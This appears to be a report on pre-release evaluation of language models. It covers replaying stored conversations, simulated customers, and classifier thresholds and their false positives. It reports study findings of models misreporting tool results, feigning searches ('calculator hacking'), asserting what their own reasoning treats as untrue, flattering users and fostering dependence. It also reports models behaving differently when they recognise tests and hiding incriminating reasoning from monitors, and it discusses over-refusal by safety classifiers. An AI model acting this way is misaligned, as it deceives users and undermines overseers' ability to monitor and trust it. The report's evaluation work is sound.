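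Rare behaviors are hard to find even when they are serious. In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues correctly found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice more often than the original. The difference appeared in only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4%), but always in the same direction, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. Pope and colleagues' test would probably have missed it on this mixed set of prompts, because it scores replies one at a time and loses the advantage of pairing. Testing the financial questions separately would have made the difference much easier to detect.

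The results also depend on the judge. When Pope and colleagues replaced the model that does the blind scoring, the average number of accepted descriptions for knowledge editing fell from 29 to 14 with one replacement and to 17 with another. The three modifications kept the same order of size under all three judges, so the order is more reliable than the counts.

A real difference may not matter, either. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found an undocumented change: the newer preview used tables in 13.9% of its replies, up from 0.7%. This would be a regression for a product that shows tables as rows of vertical bars, but harmless for one that displays them properly. The researchers had three language models rate how interesting each finding was, but such ratings can't reflect how a particular product displays tables. Once a search has found a difference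 like this, a few lines of code can count tables in the replies from every later release.

### If the new version were more flattering

None of these studies tested whether a search would find a rise in flattery, so the following example is an inference. If an old version praises the ideas of people who share their plans in 15% of its replies, and a new version does so in 50%, the result would depend on how the prompts are grouped. If those prompts form their own group, GPT-5 would be shown about three flattering replies from the old version and ten from the new, and would probably mention the difference. With 200 judgments and a judge that recognizes praise, that proposal would almost certainly pass. But if such prompts made up only 5% of a mixed group, GPT-5 would be shown at most one or two flattering replies, and even a correct proposal would almost never pass.

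The description might also hide the problem by calling the new version "warmer and more encouraging", which a team could easily read as an improvement. Pope and colleagues' instructions tell GPT-5 to concentrate on the replies' content more than their style, so it might miss praise that leaves the advice unchanged. If users liked the praise, a method like VibeCheck would list it among the traits that predict preference. Someone would still have to read examples to check whether the new version had also stopped pointing out flaws in the plans.

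The choice of prompts would probably matter most. Persona contains statements to judge, TruthfulQA contains factual questions, and BOLD contains unfinished sentences. Few of these are likely to elicit flattery. A search for flattery needs prompts in which people describe their own plans, writing or beliefs and hope for approval. The most obvious source is the product's own conversations.

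## Replaying real conversations through the new version

A product's real conversations include requests that no test author would think of, and each kind of request appears about as often as users make it. A team that replays these conversations through the new version can search the replies for unexpected changes. It can also estimate how often each known fault will occur after release, which a golden set can't do.

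### From stored conversations to a forecast

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, test a form of replay that their employer, OpenAI, calls deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one it keeps the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and drops everything after it.
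2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the live product as the team can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has recorded before.
4. The team adds any new faults to its list, fixes a grading prompt for each, and counts how often the graders flag the replayed replies. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

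Freezing the graders prevents a change in grading instructions from being mistaken for a change in the model, though the graders still make the usual errors of judge models.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 faults they tracked, 11 were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to work in the background. They forecast the fault rates for GPT-5.4 without having seen the outcomes, but their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

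### What the forecasts got right

A release decision often depends on whether a fault will become more or less common. OpenAI's existing test for this uses difficult conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and it covers only nine kinds of disallowed content. When the real rate of any of those nine changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing test. Across all 20 faults, replay predicted the direction of 84% of such changes correctly.

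Replay predicted 12 of the 13 changes correctly (92%), and the older test, which uses difficult conversations, predicted 7 (54%). Three of the older test's six errors were on extremist content, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. On the other ten changes, replay was right nine times and the older test seven times. Replay is probably better at this, but 13 cases are too few to show by how much.

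The forecast rates were also close to the real ones. Across 60 combinations of fault and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on the log scale, which compares rates by ratio. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7.

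The audit would also have caught the only new kind of misbehavior the company knows of in these releases. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. They found it retrospectively, in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, and treat the result as limited evidence because it covers a single, fairly common behavior.

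### Last release's rates did about as well

Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less work than replay. Before the GPT-5.4 study, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that replay would beat this forecast, and the results did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay was closer on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse.

The high correlation is therefore less impressive than it looks. Some faults are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so any sensible forecast will correlate with the outcome. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and about 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates.

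The table shows three of the better forecasts and three of the worst, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
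| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted that GPT-5.4 would misrepresent its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, which is the kind of warning a team wants. But it also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when in fact the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method. Excluding calculator hacking, replay and the no-change assumption would have had almost equal average scores.

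Replay beat the no-change forecast on 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Part of this difference is built into the comparison, because a no-change forecast does worst on the faults that change most. A team also can't know before release which faults those will be.

Only the first set of forecasts, which the researchers registered before GPT-5.4 came out, could have informed the release. It did not significantly beat either the no-change assumption or the difficult conversations. The researchers then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set after the release but before looking at the outcomes. This set clearly beat the difficult conversations (p = 0.006), but the advantage became borderline (p = 0.047) when the researchers corrected two errors they had found after seeing the outcomes. They say nobody should treat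 it as confirmed.

### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay environment differs from the live product, or because users talk to the new model differently. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Any gap between that replay and the real GPT-5.4 rates comes from the environment. To measure the effect of the change in conversations, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2 conversations with its replies to GPT-5.4 conversations.

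The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect that they ran the model through different software from the live product, a difference they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a company can repair its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But errors from the environment and from the old conversations can also partly cancel. If the environment halves a fault's rate and the old conversations raise it by half, the forecast is 75% of the true rate, and the replay looks more accurate than it is.

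Each replay also stops after one reply, so it can't show how users would have responded. If the new version draws people into longer or more personal conversations, the stored prefixes won't contain the later messages. The researchers tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and saw no meaningful improvement, but simulation may still help with faults that build up over a conversation.

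Variation in a fault's rate while the model stays the same also limits any forecast. For the median fault, the rate varied more within one release than between consecutive releases. The change of model mattered more only for the faults that varied most. At face value, this means that the model is only one of several things that affect these rates, and that a team should replay its most recent conversations instead of a sample spread over months.

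However, the comparison is confounded because OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during each release, so some of the variation within a release may come from configuration changes. Chance probably also contributes. The 200,000 GPT-5 conversations span about 14 weeks, or about 15,000 a week. A fault that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would appear once or twice in a typical week, and its weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero even if nothing had changed.

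### Tests that a model can recognize

Another possible advantage of replay over written tests is that the model is less likely to recognize it as a test. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the test underestimates how often it misbehaves with users. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 1% of ordinary tasks but in only 0.1% of tasks it recognizes as tests. A test set that it always recognizes would make the problem look ten times rarer than it is, and adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't help.

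Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

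Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it while working. In tests of whether the model would scheme or cheat, 1.2% to 26.8% of its written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an evaluation, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Reasoning about oversight more generally, such as how someone might check the answer, appeared in 62% to 76% of those tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. On every measure, the rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

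These figures make replay look better than written tests, but they don't show that GPT-5.2 behaved better because it recognized a test. OpenAI also points out that many of its own safety tests use real conversations and don't have this problem. The researchers measured recognition by replaying GPT-5.2's conversations through GPT-5.2 itself. When a team replays an old model's conversations through a new one, a capable model might notice that the earlier replies are in a different style, but nobody has reported testing this.

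### Replies that depend on tools

Tool calls, such as those in calculator hacking, are the hardest part of a replay to get right. A stored conversation may contain a web search whose results have since changed, or an edit to a file that no longer exists. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to prevent.

One solution is to reuse the recorded tool results. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose mock replay for a system that investigates computer outages. The new prompt or model receives exactly the tool results that the old version got, and a report compares the two versions' conclusions step by step. They plan to try this on 50 stored incidents but have no results yet. The method works only while the new version makes the same tool calls as the old one. If the old version checked a database's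 memory and the new one checks its network, the stored result doesn't contain the information the new version requested.

Williams and colleagues instead have a language model generate the tool's reply. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding assistant. The simulating model had access to the original run and a database of past tool replies. It could also run commands on a copy of the code from the time of the task, and it had read-only access to network services. A second model then received one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

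That result shows only that one model, GPT-5.4, couldn't tell the difference. A better check is to compare fault rates on simulated and real tasks. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4's coding tasks through GPT-5.4, the rates roughly agreed within the margin of error.

OpenAI has since used the method in actual releases. For the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, it replayed the same internal coding tasks through GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often, almost always in minor ways, such as treating existing work as its own or changing code when the user had only asked a question. More serious misbehavior appeared in 0.01% of cases for both models. OpenAI described its forecasts for ordinary ChatGPT conversations as "still experimental" because the rates from replaying GPT-5.4 were visibly different from those in its real use.

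OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in simulations of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor that raises the flags relies on that reasoning, part of the drop may come from misbehavior it failed to detect.

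### Simulated customers

A team can also replace the user with a model, so the conversation continues past the first reply. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screen Before You Serve* for the support assistants of Nubank, a digital bank. Their simulator, Snowglobe, has a language model play a customer with a given personality and problem, and makes up the results of the assistant's tool calls. Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, and the rest work for Nubank.

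An evaluation of the Snowglobe simulator compared four versions of an assistant that Nubank had already used with customers, taking 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations for each. Judges scored both sets for faults such as failing to reissue a card. Across the four versions, simulated and real scores correlated at 0.74. The simulator identified the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the two in the middle. With only four versions, though, unrelated scores would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. A simpler simulator without Snowglobe's planning ranked last the version that did best with real customers.

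The simulated customers were not very lifelike. They typed a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, and sent six messages instead of three. Bank staff who read the conversations without labels correctly identified 42 of 50 real ones and 35 of 50 simulated ones. An assistant that handles long, patient explanations from customers well could therefore score better in simulation than it would with real customers who type only "card didn't arrive".

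Nubank then used the simulator to develop a successor assistant, including changes to its prompt. According to the judge, the starting version handed the customer to a human unnecessarily in 22.4% of simulated conversations. Three revisions did worse, at 28.8% to 34.0%, and were never used with customers. The fourth lowered the rate to 16.0%. If each figure comes from 250 conversations, as in the earlier comparison, the rise from 22.4% to 34.0% is statistically significant, but the drop to 16.0% falls just short. The developers had revised the last prompt using simulated examples, so part of its improvement may be a better fit to the simulator.

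The successor later did better than the old assistant in a live test with customers. That supports the process as a whole, but the successor also handled more kinds of request, so the test can't isolate the effect of the prompt changes. Because the rejected versions never went live, nobody knows whether customers would have disliked them too. The simulation bypassed the bank's real systems, so it could not reveal a slow database or a failed reissue request.

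### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers and new products have no stored conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat through recent OpenAI models and compared the fault rates with those in real use. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT models.

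Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would show more of a given fault 63.9% of the time. Replaying WildChat also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the conversations predate that behavior. So a new model can show its own faults on old prompts, provided the prompts resemble the situations in which those faults occur.

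Forecasts based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large as for other faults when the fault was one of six connected with tools and longer tasks, such as misreporting finished work. About two-thirds of WildChat conversations have two user messages or fewer, and 3% contain only a greeting. Outsiders also can't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Hiding that reasoning from the grader made the forecasts only somewhat worse on average, but much worse for whether a model had concealed its uncertainty.

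The mismatch would probably be greater for a specialized product than it was for ChatGPT, the source of both WildChat and the real conversations. Developers of a tax assistant could use WildChat to check for rudeness or invented facts, but would learn little about how the assistant handles tax questions.

### Replaying a prompt edit

Williams and colleagues tested replay on new models. How well it works for system prompt changes mostly has to be inferred, but the problem is easier in some ways. A team can replay the same prefixes with the old and new prompts, on the same model, in the same week. OpenAI used this design to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5.

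Errors in the replay environment matter less when the team compares the old and new prompts in that same environment. Suppose the model invents tool results half as often in replay as in real use. If an edit raises the true rate from 0.2% to 0.4%, the replayed rate rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, and the team still sees it double. The error cancels only if it affects both prompts equally. If the replay lacks a tool that the fault requires, the replayed rate is zero with either prompt, and the team misses an edit that doubles the fault's true rate.

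The team should compare the new prompt's replies with newly generated replies from the old prompt, not with the stored ones. The stored replies came from the live product, so comparing against them would mix the effect of the edit with every other difference between the live product and the replay. The team can still measure those other differences by comparing the old prompt's new replies with the stored ones.

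Prefixes contain earlier replies written under the old prompt, and models tend to continue in the style of the conversation so far. This may be a bigger problem for prompt edits than for new models. If the edit asks for shorter answers, the sixth reply may stay long because the first five were. Replay would then understate the effect that customers would notice once every reply followed the new prompt. The team can check this by looking separately at prefixes that contain only one user message, which have no earlier reply to imitate.

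Sample size limits small teams more than large ones. With 20,000 replayed conversations per prompt, a team could reliably detect that a fault's rate had doubled only if the fault affects at least 0.12% of replies. Only four of the 20 faults that OpenAI tracked were that common in GPT-5.4's real use. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Most teams can therefore use replay to find changes in ordinary behavior, such as tone, refusals or tool errors, but will need targeted tests for rare harms.

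### The privacy cost

A replay uses customers' conversations for a purpose they may not have expected. OpenAI included only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It automatically removed account identifiers and identifiable information, and published only overall rates.

These protections also make the forecasts less accurate. The sample left out business customers, Temporary Chats, programs that call the models directly and, for technical reasons, any conversation with an attached file, so the results are least informative about those uses. People who agree to share their data may also behave differently from people who don't. Removing personal details can change what a grader sees, and OpenAI suspects that this caused false alarms for fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 tests. The company hasn't explained how the errors arose, but a reply that correctly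 repeated a user's details may have looked invented once those details were missing from the conversation.

When a smaller company wants to switch to another provider's model, replaying the conversations also means sending them to a company its customers never dealt with. It could ask the new provider not to keep the data, or run the replay on its own machines if the new model's weights are public. It could also use simulated customers, or let a model inside the protected system write new requests with the same mix of topics as the real ones, as Microsoft did for its office assistant. Both methods keep customers' words from the new provider, but the company then has to show that the invented conversations resemble the real ones, and a small live release may be the first good evidence of that.

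## Moving the threshold of a safety classifier

Testing a new threshold for a safety classifier usually takes less work than testing a new prompt. To test a prompt on stored conversations, a team has to generate new replies. To test a threshold, the team can count how many stored messages it would block, because the classifier has already scored them. It is harder to find out how many of those messages should be blocked.

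### Two error rates and one curve

A safety classifier gives each message a score, perhaps from 0 to 1, that tends to be higher if the message breaks the product's rules. But some acceptable messages score higher than some violations, so any practical threshold blocks some acceptable messages and lets some violations through. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable messages that the classifier blocks, and the catch rate is the share of violations that it blocks.

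Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 messages in a week, 1,000 of which break its rules, and the team considers lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7.

| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 900 (90%) | 950 (95%) | +50 |
| Violations missed | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Acceptable messages blocked | 9,990 (1%) | 19,980 (2%) | +9,990 |
| Violations as a share of all blocked messages | 8.3% | 4.5% | |

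The new threshold catches 50 more violations but adds about 200 wrong blocks for each one. A team that looks only at the average might not notice this, because wrong blocks per violation caught rise only from 11 to 21.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the product up and to the right along the curve. Raising the curve requires a different classifier. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the catch rate by 5 points and the false-positive rate by 1, so the curve has a slope of 5 over that range. The curve usually flattens as the threshold falls, so each further catch brings more false positives.

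The AUC that Pope and colleagues used to test their descriptions is the area under such a curve. AUC is a poor guide to choosing a classifier for a product because it covers false-positive rates up to 100%, and a product that blocked even 5% of acceptable messages would be hard to use.

### Why the base rate matters

The number of extra wrong blocks per extra catch equals the number of acceptable messages per violation divided by the slope of the curve. Here that is 999/5, or about 200. The slope depends on the classifier and the 999 on the base rate, which is the share of messages that break the rules, so the same move from 0.8 to 0.7 has very different results in products with different base rates.

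| Violations per million messages | Extra violations caught | Extra wrong blocks | Wrong blocks per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 9,900 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 9,990 | 200 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 20,000 |

A threshold change that blocks more content is worth making if letting one violation through does more harm than the wrong blocks added to catch it. At 200 added wrong blocks per extra violation caught, the change is probably not worth making for a filter that stops insults, but it may be for a filter that stops help with weapons.

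The harm of wrongly flagging a request depends on what the product does next. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers send suspicious cybersecurity requests made to GPT-5.3-Codex to a less capable model, so a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, but of somewhat lower quality. For some models, OpenAI may also suspend access when a customer's suspicious traffic exceeds set limits. The suspension can cover a whole organization if it hasn't given each user an identifier.

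A limit on flags per account magnifies the effect of a threshold change. Suppose a product suspends anyone who gets ten flags in a month, and a blameless user sends 500 messages. At a 1% false-positive rate, that user would get five flags on average and have about a 3% chance of reaching ten. At 2%, the chance is about 54%. OpenAI says it warns individual users and has a person review the case before suspending them, which should prevent many of these suspensions.

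### Labeling only the messages that change sides

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 changes the outcome only for messages that score between the two. In the example, these 10,040 messages are about 1% of traffic, and they include 50 violations and 9,990 acceptable messages. All other messages cancel out of the comparison, as unchanged pairs do in McNemar's test. The team can therefore count the affected messages and have people label a random sample of them.

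If the labelers read 1,000 of these messages, they should find about five violations, which implies 50 extra catches in the whole band. This estimate is rough because with only five violations, the 95% interval runs from about 85 to 610 wrong blocks per catch. Labeling the entire band would remove this uncertainty and take about 56 hours at 20 seconds per message.

Deciding whether to make the change may take far fewer labels. Suppose the team would accept at most 20 wrong blocks per catch. If the change exactly met that limit, a sample of 200 messages from the band would contain nine or ten violations on average. If the sample contains only one, as it typically would here, the team can reject the change. A random sample of 200 messages from all traffic would contain about two from the band, and those would almost certainly include no violations.

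The method takes more work when the classifier doesn't score every message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system that Anthropic built to save computing time. A lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one, which decides what to block. In one version, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Lowering the first threshold would send more messages to the second classifier, and the team would have to run it on the additional messages because they have no stored second-stage scores.

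Raising a threshold can be harder to test than lowering it. The second classifier in the Anthropic system reads the model's reply as well as the user's message. A message that the old threshold blocked may have no stored reply, or only part of one, so the team has to replay the message to see what the model would have written.

### What counts as a violation

Labelers need a written policy that stays the same throughout the comparison. Suppose the band contains 50 clear violations and 500 borderline messages, such as questions about lock-picking in a product whose rules mention burglary. If labelers count the borderline messages as acceptable, the classifier wrongly blocks about 200 messages for each violation it catches. If they count them as violations, that number falls to 17. The threshold and the messages are the same in both cases, so a team that changed its reading of the rules between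 two tests could mistake the drop for an improvement in the classifier.

Labelers' false flags distort the result just as a judge's do. If labelers wrongly mark 1% of the acceptable messages as violations, they add about 100 false violations to the 50 real ones, and the new threshold appears to block 66 acceptable messages for each violation it catches. A second person can correct most of these errors by rereading only the messages marked as violations.

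A policy change can affect such a comparison. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because the new model is now allowed to search for software vulnerabilities. Blocking such a search now counts as an error, though it was often what the company intended under the earlier policy. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the change in rules, and Anthropic doesn't say how much. Labeling the same messages under each policy would separate the effect of the new rules from any change in the classifier's accuracy.

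### Violations that neither threshold catches

In the example, 50 violations score below 0.7, so neither threshold catches them, and labeling the band does not find them. Calculating the catch rates of 90% and 95% also requires the total number of violations, which a team can only estimate by examining messages that the product allowed.

The direct way to measure the catch rate is to label a random sample of allowed messages. At the new threshold, the product allows 979,070 messages, and about one in 19,600 of them is a violation. A sample of 10,000 has a 60% chance of containing no violations. If it does contain none, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 290 missed violations, so the catch rate could be anywhere from 76% to 100%. Finding 20 violations would take about 390,000 labels.

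Sampling more heavily just below the threshold improves the estimate, provided the team weights the results to compensate. Suppose the 20,000 highest-scoring allowed messages contain 35 of the 50 missed violations. If the team labels 4,000 of these messages, it should find about seven violations, each representing five. Labeling another 6,000 of the remaining 959,000 messages will probably turn up none, but a single violation there would represent about 160 and make the estimate jump. The second sample is still necessary because only it can show whether the classifier gives low scores to a whole category of violations.

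A similar gap affects some of the evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. To compare the safeguards of several models, the company sampled traffic on vulnerability discovery, graded it with a language model and measured how much of it each system blocked. The sample came from traffic that Anthropic's monitoring probes had picked up, so it leaves out anything the probes missed, though the comparison can still rank the systems on the traffic it includes. Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on a separate set of harmful examples, so that test can't show how close the threshold is to letting something through.

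### Test sets of harmless requests that look harmful

Over-blocking is easier to measure because testers can write harmless requests that a crude filter would block. XSTest includes 250 such prompts, which use words that are innocent in context, such as "kill" for ending a computer process or "bomb" for failing an exam.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.80% on XSTest for a guard model called Arbiter. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 4.00% for another model and presents the difference as an improvement. These rates correspond to 12 and 10 errors on 250 prompts, a difference that chance could easily produce.

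Such rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic, where few messages are as misleading as these. F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, don't carry over either. The second model's F1 score is 95.26% on a test set with many violations. At the base rate of the worked example, a classifier that caught every violation and wrongly blocked 4% of acceptable messages would score about 5%.

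A classifier can also have a low false-positive rate because it blocks very little overall. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) ran three guard systems on 1,805 harmless prompts, 1,000 of them from OR-Bench, another set that tests over-refusal. Llama Guard rejected 33, GradSafe 3 and JBShield 1. But Llama Guard also stopped more attacks than the other two, whose low false-positive rates the paper attributes to more permissive rules.

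*TRACE* (2026) measured false-positive and false-negative rates for 18 guard models. The ShieldGemma models and LlamaGuard-2 had much higher false-positive than false-negative rates, which *TRACE* describes as severe over-refusal, while other models let through a lot of unsafe content. Some of these differences may only reflect each model's choice of threshold. A model that blocks too much might do well at a higher threshold, so a fair comparison requires testing models at the same false-positive rate or across all thresholds.

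*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts both classifier blocks and model refusals, because users don't care which one stopped their request. Without any safeguard, the tested model failed to answer 8 of 100 harmless prompts. With a guard model, the total was 26. A system prompt that encouraged refusals raised the total to 39, although the prompt contained no filter. On a sample of 400 OR-Bench prompts, 86% went unanswered with that system prompt. A prompt edit can therefore cause over-refusal that the classifier's own false-positive rate doesn't include. The 100-prompt results are rough, since the 95% interval around 26 runs from about 18 to 35.

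### What developers publish about deployed classifiers

Developers also measure how often their classifiers act on real traffic. Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for users' messages and another for the model's replies, and it refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their two-stage system on live traffic without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05%.

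Those are shares of all traffic, so they include correct blocks. They also limit how many violations the system could be catching. At 0.05%, it flags 500 messages in a million, so if 1,000 of that million broke the rules, it would miss at least half. The figure makes sense because these classifiers look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is presumably much rarer than 1,000 messages in a million.

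A classifier with a low overall false-positive rate can still have a high one in a particular subject. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At the same level of protection against misuse, larger classifiers made fewer such errors, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't capable enough at chemistry to distinguish difficult questions from dangerous ones.

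Companies also report rates per session, which are easy to misread. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can include sessions where the safeguards triggered for good reason, so it is not a false-positive rate. It can also be much higher than the rate per message. If a session has 20 messages that trigger independently, a 5% rate per session is only 0.26% per message. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief read the figure as a false-positive rate of roughly 5% and reported far more blocks on legitimate security prompts. Security teams would see more blocks than the average user anyway, because the classifiers cover their subject.

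### Fable 5, a boundary that users noticed

Fable 5 is the best-documented recent case of users noticing how strict a developer had made its safety classifiers. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with what it calls a safety margin, meaning that the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones, which has the same effect as a low threshold. When a classifier fired, a less capable model, at first Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch.

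Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that, the day after the release, the downgrade triggered when Fable 5 was asked what protein is. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, although the safeguards triggered in fewer than one session in 20.

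Some of the safeguards were originally invisible. Anthropic planned to degrade its answers to requests about developing leading language models without telling the user. After an outcry it made the intervention visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff". Besides raising a question of honesty, hidden blocks make a classifier's mistakes harder to detect. Users can't report a wrong block they don't know about, so complaints would stay low even if the classifier made many mistakes.

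A US government order led Anthropic to suspend the model on 12 June. It returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. it-daily's *False Positives* describes later reports from developers. In one, a request to find unused lines of code triggered the switch to the older model. People working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and ordinary terms in that kind of programming, such as "unsafe" and "hook", could set off the classifier. These individual reports don't show how common the problem was.

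On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. It had rewritten the classifier's rules in more detail and retrained it, so the policy and the trade-off curve between missed violations and wrong blocks changed, along with the classifier's position on that curve. The company says it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but it published no figure for the violations that now get through. Without that figure, outsiders can't calculate how many wrong blocks the change avoids for each additional violation it misses. Labeling a sample of the requests that the launch classifier blocked and the new one allows would provide the missing figure.

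### Who gets the wrong blocks

An average false-positive rate can also hide differences between languages. The table splits the worked example's 999,000 acceptable messages into two invented groups.

| Messages | Number | Wrongly blocked at 0.8 | Wrongly blocked at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main language | 899,100 | 6,993 (0.8%) | 9,990 (1.1%) |
| Second language | 99,900 | 2,997 (3%) | 9,990 (10%) |
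| All | 999,000 | 9,990 (1%) | 19,980 (2%) |

Speakers of the second language send a tenth of the acceptable messages but get 70% of the additional wrong blocks. Their false-positive rate more than triples, while the overall rate doubles. Differences like this can arise when a classifier's training data contains little of a language. The judges that Zhou, Luo and colleagues tested were much less accurate in Swahili and Yoruba than in European languages.

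About 70% of the sampled messages that change sides would be in the second language. To see the problem, the team has to compare that share with the language's share of all traffic, not just read the messages. It could then set a separate threshold for each language. But if the classifier's curve is worse in the second language, thresholds that equalize the rate of wrong blocks will catch a smaller share of violations in that language than in the first.

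For groups that a company doesn't record, such as religious groups, the team can write pairs of messages that differ only in the group they mention. If a question about planning a wedding stays below the threshold with "Baptist" and crosses it with "Muslim", the team has found a fault that it couldn't find in the traffic statistics.

### When the team replaces the classifier

A score of 0.7 from one classifier doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from another. If a new classifier tends to give higher scores, keeping the old threshold might triple the number of blocks, even if the new classifier is better at telling violations from acceptable messages. This also applies to a retrained version of the same classifier.

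Cunningham and colleagues compared systems by setting each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat. A team can do the same by scoring a set of ordinary conversations with the new classifier and picking the threshold that the top 0.1% exceed. With 100,000 conversations, only 100 score above the threshold, so the true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 0.08% to 0.12%. The refusal rates match only on traffic like WildChat's, which contains fewer long technical tasks than many current products handle.

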